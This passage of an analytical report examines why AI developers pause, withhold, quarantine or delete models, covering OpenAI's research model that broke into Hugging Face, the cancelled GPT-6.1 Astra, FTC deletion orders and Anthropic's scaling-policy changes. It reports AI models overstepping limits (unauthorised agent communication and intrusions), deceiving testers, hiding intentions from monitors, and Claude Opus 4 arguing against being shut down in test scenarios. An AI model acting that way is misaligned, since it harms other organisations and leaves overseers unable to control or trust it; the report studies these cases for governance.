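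FutureSearch, a forecasting company, left its central estimate of Anthropic's future revenue unchanged after the order. It lowered only its pessimistic estimate of the company's stock-market value, from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after access returned. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they fit the other evidence that the shutdown did little harm to current sales and made investors worry that the government could switch off Anthropic's best model again.

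The safeguards may have cost Anthropic more than the temporary shutdown, because a safeguard that customers dislike can reduce sales for as long as the model is on the market. To catch misuse, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it says "carries real costs for us with customers". When explaining the company's weak third quarter, Mowshowitz mentions this policy, the unpopularity of recent Opus models and the appeal of OpenAI's Astra, but not the shutdown.

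### The research model that OpenAI quarantined

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. An internal research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was mainly responsible. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models at the time.

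OpenAI stopped the model about two months after the first sign of trouble. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating without permission and using the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. Much as at GM, the people who could have acted lacked information that others in the company had. A security alert on 19 July led to a proper investigation, and by 28 July the company had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers, according to its update on the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

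The quarantine cost OpenAI no sales, because it had never planned to release the model. Responding to the incident was more expensive. Experts quoted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) thought the investigation probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI also expected its new safety measures, which include more monitoring by other AI models, to add about 20% to the computing needed for some kinds of training. That extra cost will continue, and because OpenAI spends billions of dollars on computing, it could soon exceed the cost of the investigation.

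OpenAI lost some of the research it could have done with the model, though less than if it had kept no records. OpenAI explained the model's behaviour largely from logs of its reasoning and actions, which supports the idea that good logs can replace part of a dangerous model's research value. The weights still exist in encrypted form, but OpenAI did not announce who can decrypt them or whether it intends to delete them.

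OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on the market, although the model took part in the same incident and its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. There was a reasonable case for treating the two models differently, because the research model did most of the damage and customers use Sol with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual setup could make an attempted break-in more than 100 times less likely, but in later tests without those safeguards, Sol tried to get into decoy systems 56% of the time. Withdrawing Sol would have disappointed paying customers, while quarantining the research model affected only OpenAI's own staff.

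### The training pause and the delay to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed development of GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, because the model was so good at breaking into well-protected computer systems. The company's own rules required it to slow down. On 7 August 2026, when it announced that Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold, OpenAI said it would also suspend any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company told the White House about the delay voluntarily.

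On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident. This was its first such pause for safety reasons. Smaller training runs then resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI kept the larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Work on products for customers continued throughout.

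OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days. It had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much the slowdown delayed the release.

OpenAI described the cost of its new security measures as "great" without giving a figure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the company trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. If 100,000 chips had stood idle for two weeks at $2 an hour each, the pause itself would have wasted about $67 million of computing. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI's newest chips probably cost more than that to rent, but the company could also have used many of them for other work. $67 million is only about 0.13% of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to computing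 for the year.

Delaying the release could have cost OpenAI more than the idle chips did. If a model sells for about a year and a half, four weeks is roughly 5% of its commercial life, and the first weeks are usually the most profitable. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. Releasing Astra in early August would have given OpenAI more time before those competitors caught up.

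OpenAI used at least some of the delay to improve Astra's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a test of ways to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol, and never went after the decoy systems. These results compare Astra with an older model, not with Astra before the delay, so they do not show how much the safeguards improved during that time. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes hide dangerous intentions from its monitors when testers told it to, and that Sol was easier to monitor. The company released Astra anyway, but allowed only approved testers to use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

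Astra's weights are in commercial use. OpenAI now encrypts the checkpoints of Astra and similar models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This makes the stored copies harder to steal. It is one of the few changes in these cases that reduce the risk from storing a model, as opposed to running it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what people had asked without checking with them first, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI has not said when it discovered these problems or how much the model had cost.

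OpenAI had a good replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before the cancellation, and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI also considered GPT-6 Astra its best-behaved model so far, so customers who stayed with it got a safer product. They did not get the major improvement OpenAI had expected from GPT-6.1, especially in doing long tasks without human help. But a model that oversteps its instructions is particularly dangerous when nobody is watching it, so the fault undermined GPT-6.1's main selling point.

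GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so GPT-6.1 would have been OpenAI's best model for at most two months if it had been released in October as planned. GPT-6.1's extra profit over the best substitute (V in the earlier formulas) was therefore probably small even before the failed tests. However, GPT-6.2's release date may be partly a result of the cancellation, because OpenAI had a reason to release GPT-6.2 quickly once GPT-6.1 had failed.

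The fate of the weights is unknown. News reports say OpenAI "shelved" the model, but this may mean only that OpenAI withheld the model from customers. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", but OpenAI did not say whether its staff would stop using GPT-6.1. OpenAI may also have repaired GPT-6.1 by further training and released the result as GPT-6.2, in which case it would have given up only a few weeks of sales.

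### The cases compared

| Model | Danger | Response | Who decided | Known cost | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattered users and encouraged bad decisions | Rolled back after about three days | OpenAI | None reported | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Withheld from the public for nine weeks | Anthropic | Some lost sales, amount unknown | In use by partners |
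| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon got past Fable's safeguards | Disabled for everyone; Fable 5 returned after 19 days | US government | No measured loss | Kept and back in use |
| OpenAI's internal research model | Broke into other computer systems | Quarantined since July 2026 | OpenAI | $4–15 million of computing for the investigation | Encrypted |
| GPT-6 Astra | Very good at breaking into protected systems | Two-week pause in some training; released 27 days after the slowdown was announced | OpenAI | Not disclosed | In use |
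| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deceived testers and exceeded its instructions | Release cancelled | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The research model is the only one that clearly went out of use while OpenAI kept its weights under restriction. Astra, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back or went on sale within weeks. OpenAI has not said what happened to the weights of the flattering GPT-4o update, which customers never got back, or of GPT-6.1, which they never received.

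### Customers, substitutes and successors

The next table compares the outcomes with three possible explanations. It includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI kept on sale after the Hugging Face incident. "Skill" means people could misuse the model's abilities, and "conduct" means the model itself behaved badly.

| Model | Many customers | Close substitute | Main danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
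| GPT-4o update | Yes | Yes | Conduct | Given up |
| Internal research model | No | Probably | Conduct | Quarantined |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Yes | Conduct | Never released |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | No | Skill | Public version after nine weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Skill | Released after four weeks |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Partly | Skill | On sale until the government intervened |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Partly | Conduct | Stayed on sale |

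Developers seem to find it easier to hold a model back when it has no customers. They chose to delay, withhold or quarantine all four models that had few or no customers, while Sol and Fable 5 stayed on sale until the government intervened. The GPT-4o update was an exception, because OpenAI replaced it within days even though it had hundreds of millions of users. Having customers makes a model harder to withdraw mainly when the company has no equally good replacement to offer them.

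Whether a company had a close substitute for a model better predicts whether it gave the model up or only delayed it. OpenAI had close substitutes for the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1, and probably for its research model, because it was training several others at the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were well ahead of their owners' other models, and both led to a public release within about two months. Customers also affect which models count as substitutes. In August 2025, OpenAI thought GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, but enough paying users disagreed that it had to bring GPT-4o back.

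The prospect of a successor explains less about these decisions, because nearly every frontier model in 2026 had one within months. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 after about a month, but still did the work to make Astra fit for release. A successor probably matters only when the older model would have almost no time to earn money, as with GPT-6.1.

The type of danger could explain the same pattern. Developers gave up three models that behaved badly, but found ways to release models that were dangerous because of their skills. Developers can reduce misuse by filtering requests and vetting customers, but a model that deceives its own developer is much harder to make safe with filters. Sol fits this explanation less well, but its fault appeared when OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards. Seven cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart, because the models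 that behaved badly were also the ones with close substitutes.

The sample is also unrepresentative. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publicise most of these decisions, and showing restraint can help a company's reputation. The public learned about the research model because it had attacked another company, which disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Developers may have quietly shelved or deleted other internal models, or kept using some that they should have withdrawn.

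None of these cases shows whether a company would accept a large, permanent loss. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks and could still sell Opus. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 when it had a model almost as good on the market and a better one on the way. No leading developer is known to have permanently withdrawn a model because it was dangerous when most of the company's revenue depended on that model and it had no close substitute.

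## Deletion ordered by regulators and courts

American regulators have made several companies delete AI models, usually for training them on data the companies had no right to use. In the cases with public information about the model's value, the owner had little left to lose by deleting it. Agencies and courts have much less experience with models worth billions. The law also sometimes forbids a company from deleting a model.

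### Everalbum and the orders around it

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. It trained face recognition software on its users' photos, misled some users about their control over this, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. Everalbum had to delete the data and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" it. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the company had 90 days to destroy the models.

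If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the product it had made from them. The company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had complied. This requirement discourages lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as overlooking a backup.

Everalbum probably lost little from the order. The company, by then called Paravision, said that in September 2020 it had already released a new face recognition model that used none of the Ever photos.

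*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces model deletion orders back to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The table compares that order with some later ones.

| Company | What it did wrong | What it had to delete besides the data | Value of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Collected Facebook users' data under false pretences | Algorithms and equations derived from the data | The company was already bankrupt |
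| WW International (2022) | Collected children's data unlawfully through Kurbo, a weight-loss app | Models and algorithms built with the data | Unknown |
| Ring (2023) | Misused customers' video recordings | Models built from the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible | Unknown |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Models and algorithms derived from customers' images | Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020 |
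| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla (2025) | Collected or sold location data without proper consent | Models and algorithms built with the data | Unknown |

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, also paid a $1.5 million penalty. Its revenue in 2021 was about $1.2 billion, mostly from weight-loss programmes for adults, so losing a model trained on Kurbo's data can hardly have hurt it.

Rite Aid's case most closely resembles one about an unsafe model, because the FTC objected to what the system did as well as to how the company handled data. The system's false alerts led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent shoppers. But Rite Aid had switched the system off more than three years before the settlement, so the order did not test whether the company would give up a model it still wanted.

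The FTC now seems less inclined to seek such orders. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. The settlement included no fine, because the FTC cannot impose one for this kind of violation. It also did not bind Clarifai, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models.

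On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people viewed deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Three months earlier, the FTC had cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that the agency thought the case unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr order had not required deleting a model, so an order that did would be even harder to defend against that objection.

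### Losing a whole model over one blog post

The FTC's deletion orders usually cover any model trained "in whole or in part" on unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and argues that it can be grossly disproportionate. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If OpenAI had unlawfully used those works, or even one 500-word blog post, the rule would have required it to delete the whole model, although the model's skill at programming or translation hardly depends on either.

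Lawyers often call these orders algorithmic disgorgement, after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. But as Wilf-Townsend points out, ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrong. Under a model deletion order, the company loses the whole model, even if it acted in good faith and the data at issue added almost nothing to the model's value.

The threat of deletion could also distort settlements. Suppose an author with a $3,000 claim had a 1% chance of winning an order to delete the model in the first example, which would cost $350 million to replace. The company's expected loss from deletion would be $3.5 million, so it would be better off paying the author $3 million, a thousand times the claim, than going to court. Thousands of other authors could then make the same demand.

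Supporters of deletion reply that milder penalties do not deter large companies. A company that pays a fine but keeps the model may still profit, and it can continue using the model in ways that harm people. To take away that profit, a regulator would have to work out how much the company had earned from the unlawful data, which is very difficult. Deletion avoids that calculation. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wanted companies to learn from these orders that collecting data illegally to train AI was "not worth it".

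Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this, including that a penalty can reasonably exceed the harm when many offenders escape. If regulators caught one offender in ten, a penalty of ten times the harm would make the average cost of offending equal to the harm. But deletion costs a company the value of its model, which may be a million times the harm or less than it.

Both sides of this argument tend to assume that the model is still valuable when the order arrives. The FTC opened its OkCupid investigation after a 2019 newspaper article and settled in 2026. A leading AI model stays on the market for about a year and a half, so deleting the original weights after seven years would not punish the developer much or deter others. The order would matter more if it also covered newer models. The FTC's wording would cover a successor trained on the same data, and might cover one trained on the old model's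 answers.

### When Wilf-Townsend would allow deletion

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge start with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually fair. If little does, the judge could still order deletion if the company knowingly broke the law or the model would go on causing serious harm.

The reasoning resembles how courts treat a building that extends onto a neighbour's land. A court will usually let the building stand and make its owner compensate the neighbour if the mistake was honest, the intrusion is small and removal would be very expensive. Wilf-Townsend would also have the judge consider other people affected, such as businesses that rely on the model, and less destructive remedies. These include output filters, further training, and a fee each time the model reproduces protected work.

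Although Wilf-Townsend designed this test for unlawful data, it suggests how a judge might treat a dangerous model. A real chance of mass harm would weigh heavily in favour of deletion, even if the model were worth billions. But the judge would also have to consider whether a less costly remedy would be enough, and the company would surely propose quarantine. The judge would find it as hard as a company's board would to estimate the chance of a disaster.

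### Copyright claims against valuable models

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models trained on its articles. American copyright law allows a judge to order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies, and a model that can repeat an article word for word may be such an item. But the judge can refuse, and must consider the hardship to each side and the public interest. A model's high value is therefore a legal argument for keeping it, especially if many customers depend on it. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion.

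Anthropic settled a similar dispute that year for $1.5 billion. It had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, and agreed to pay about $3,000 each for 482,460 of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). The settlement also required it to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, but not to delete any models. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary from the authors' lawyers, adds that Anthropic certified that it had not used the files in any commercial model. Authors can still sue over what the models write, because the settlement does not cover those claims.

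The authors had weak legal grounds for demanding the models' deletion, because the judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful, though keeping a pirated library was not. The settlement is therefore poor evidence that the models' value protected them. It does show that a large developer can afford to pay $1.5 billion, about three times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, to end a lawsuit with its models intact.

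The FTC's decisions are also hard to interpret. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings and using them to train Alexa's speech recognition. The settlement restricted the use of such recordings in future training but let Amazon keep its existing models, which were probably worth far more than Everalbum's. Yet in the same year the FTC made Ring, which Amazon owns, delete models. A model's high value probably makes agencies hesitate to order its deletion, but there are too few cases to separate this effect from other factors, such as how much the unlawful data contributed to the model.

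### What the European Commission can take off the market

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission act against general-purpose models that are dangerous in themselves. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Under the Act's definitions, which were written for AI systems, withdrawal means stopping further supply and recall means taking a product away from customers who already have it. The two differ little for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can do both by switching off access.

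The Commission would normally start with milder steps. Its AI Office can demand information, test a model and discuss fixes with the developer. If the developer promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to how the EU settles competition cases, and warns that the office is understaffed.

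A developer that refuses to withdraw a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned revenue all year at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. Withdrawing an ageing model might cost a developer less than the fine.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews reported that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI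 and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By early December, the Commission had not publicly ordered a withdrawal or recall.

A gap in the law may hinder the investigations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the testing of models. OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it could not be withdrawn from the market.

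Withdrawing a model from the EU also leaves the developer with the weights. The developer loses its European sales, but it can still sell the model elsewhere and use it to train a successor. Article 93 does not mention destroying weights, though the Commission might argue that deletion is one way to reduce a serious risk. The US Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 similarly cut off access but left Anthropic with the weights.

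### When the law forbids deletion

In the United States, a company must keep evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be just after a model has caused harm. If the company loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable care of it, a federal judge can order steps to make up for the loss. If the company deleted the evidence to keep it from its opponents, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

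OpenAI may now have this duty for the research model it quarantined. In September 2026 a public interest law group sued it in California over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit "without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group's experts might want to run the model to see how readily it breaks into other systems. OpenAI would therefore take a serious legal risk by deleting the weights, even if it believed deletion was safest.

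A judge might decide that logs of the model's actions are enough, but a company cannot count on that. In the GM case, an expert found the cause only by taking two ignition switches apart. The duty also applies to the faulty version of a model, so a company that retrains a model to remove a fault may have to keep the checkpoint from before retraining, even though that is the one it would most like to delete.

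In 2025 the judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased. In July 2026 the newspaper and other publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Anthropic's settlement gave the company 30 days after the final judgment to destroy the pirated books it covered, according to the legal news site Mondaq, but the National Law Review notes that any duty to preserve evidence took priority.

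Such a duty can outlast a model's commercial life. The *New York Times* case was still going on two and a half years after it began. While a case continues, the company has to guard weights that may no longer earn anything.

The company could ask the court for permission to delete the weights, or agree with its opponents to have an independent expert test the model first, instead of keeping the model in quarantine until the case ends. A company that would rather keep a valuable model has no reason to ask, and can truthfully say that its lawyers advised against deletion. After the last case ends, the company may delete the weights, but the duty to preserve evidence does not require it to.

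## What AI companies have promised about pausing, deleting and keeping models

For 16 weeks, Anthropic had two written promises that could conflict. It promised to delete a dangerous model's weights if it could not protect them from theft, and to keep the weights of every model it had released. It dropped the deletion promise in February 2026 and has not announced any change to the other.

### How deletion entered Anthropic's policy

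In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures were not ready for them. It planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level, so that a model that only just passed one test would still be below that level at the next.

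In 2023, Anthropic promised to lock down access to a model's weights immediately if the model overshot the dangerous level. It promised only that the chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the danger "merits deletion", not that the model would be deleted.

In the same document, Anthropic committed to managing its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause in training, and said customers would keep their existing models during the pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.4, both from 2026, do not contain the financial commitment. A pause would also cost far more now than in 2023, because Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts.

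Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) went further on deletion. If a model needed stronger protection than Anthropic could provide at once, the company would first try a temporary measure that was just as safe, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If that was impossible, it would replace a model that was unsafe to offer to customers with a less capable one, and for a model it could not secure, the policy was "we will delete model weights". Deletion does not appear in Anthropic's change log entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2, so this clause probably dates from version 2.0 in October 2024.

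Anthropic's promise was firm, but it covered only the danger of storing a model. The company could therefore have kept a model that deceived its testers, as long as it guarded the weights well. It expected to need such strong restrictions only rarely, because a temporary measure would usually be available.

Anthropic could also change what counted as adequate security. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to cover theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the bigger danger. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. An easier standard makes it less likely that a company will have to delete a model.

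### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains neither the deletion clause nor the unconditional promise to pause. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

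Some promises remain, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good |
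| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has promised no delay in that case, because it would have no clear lead and at least one competitor would lack strong safety measures.

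Anthropic also sets a high bar for "highly capable" models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might fall well short of that bar. Anthropic plans safeguards and security for such a model, but does not promise to pause or delete it if those measures prove inadequate.

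Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The July version of its policy adds that it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. Anthropic must also publish regular reports on the risks of its models and explain why the benefits justify them. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to take a risk quietly, but they don't define in advance how much risk is too much.

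### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

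*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safety measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described such "wrong incentives" when defending the change.

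A decision two weeks before the rewrite shows how this could happen. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have had fairly mild consequences, and Anthropic published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway. Crossing the next one would have required security good enough to stop a government from stealing the weights. Staff facing a requirement that demanding could easily be tempted to resolve their doubts in the company's favour.

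This is a good argument against letting a company evaluate its own models under a strict rule, but a weaker one for dropping the rule, because an independent evaluator could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Removing the penalty for an alarming result makes honest reporting easier, but the report then has less effect on what the company does.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

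Many readers responded angrily to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Odysseus tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Another said the change to the policy broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

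Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically. He had hoped such policies would lead to regulation, and had suggested in earlier writing that companies include escape clauses in case a less careful competitor was about to overtake them. He had also seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy mostly supports the critics' account of what the company promised. Its only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly developing AI. A footnote rejected competition as an excuse, stating that the fact that other companies' models are dangerous "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be. But Anthropic could change the policy, including this promise, with its board's approval after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. One critic concluded that a pause ultimately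 depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

Critics also suspect that money influenced the decision. One commenter pointed out that Amodei would become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and that Karnofsky would benefit through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The timing fits this suspicion, since Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $30 billion six weeks after the change, far higher than when it made the promise. The timing also fits Anthropic's explanation, since competition had intensified and the regulation Karnofsky had hoped for had not arrived. Both sides agree that a pause had greater downsides than before, but they disagree about whether Anthropic was more concerned about the downsides for the public or for itself.

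Anthropic's argument about competition is also a much weaker explanation for the removal of the deletion clause. If rivals are careless, a company may have a reason to continue training, but it has little reason to keep weights it cannot protect, because a thief could give them to the developers Anthropic is worried about. The argument justifies keeping the weights only if those developers already have equally dangerous models. Anthropic's change log describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention deletion.

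### A pause that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic announced a pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic has not made enough progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He described the decision as proactive rather than a response to an incident.

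News reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company already has the weights if it delays only the release, but not if it delays training.

The announcement shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but not that Anthropic would accept a large loss. If the release also slips by six weeks, that is about 8% of the year and a half that a model typically stays on sale, and Anthropic can sell its existing models in the meantime. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, but the reason is unclear. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have been responding to rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

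In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for a slower pace. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. The gap suggests that a company may accept a much longer wait as a rule for everyone than it would adopt alone.

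### What other developers had promised by 2025

Four of Anthropic's competitors had also published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

| Company and date | What it would do if safeguards fell short |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not deploy a model with "high" capability; halt further development of one with "critical" capability until it had set suitable standards |
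| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not release a model that had reached a critical capability level until managers approved the case for its safety |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not release a "high" risk model; stop developing a "critical" risk model and let only a few experts reach it |
| xAI, August 2025 | Temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially more likely |

None of the four companies appears to have promised to destroy model weights. Meta's response to a critical risk comes close to quarantine, but it promised to protect such a model from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Under that wording, Meta could consider the cost of security when deciding how well to guard its most dangerous models.

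OpenAI's framework had an escape clause like the one Karnofsky recommended. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly and remained more careful than that competitor. In August 2026 OpenAI nevertheless slowed work on GPT-6 Astra under its rules. The slowdown is better evidence than the framework's wording that a written threshold can work, although the delay was short and OpenAI kept the weights.

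### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly in-house from that date. It does not cover every checkpoint, or models that fail testing before anyone has used them much. If OpenAI had made the same promise, it would probably not have had to keep GPT-6.1 Astra unless its staff were already using the model widely.

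Anthropic gave four reasons for regretting the retirement of old models. Some users are attached to a particular model's character, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic called its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes behaved dangerously when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less threatening if it does not destroy them.

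Anthropic will also interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement. Its answers included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who would miss it.

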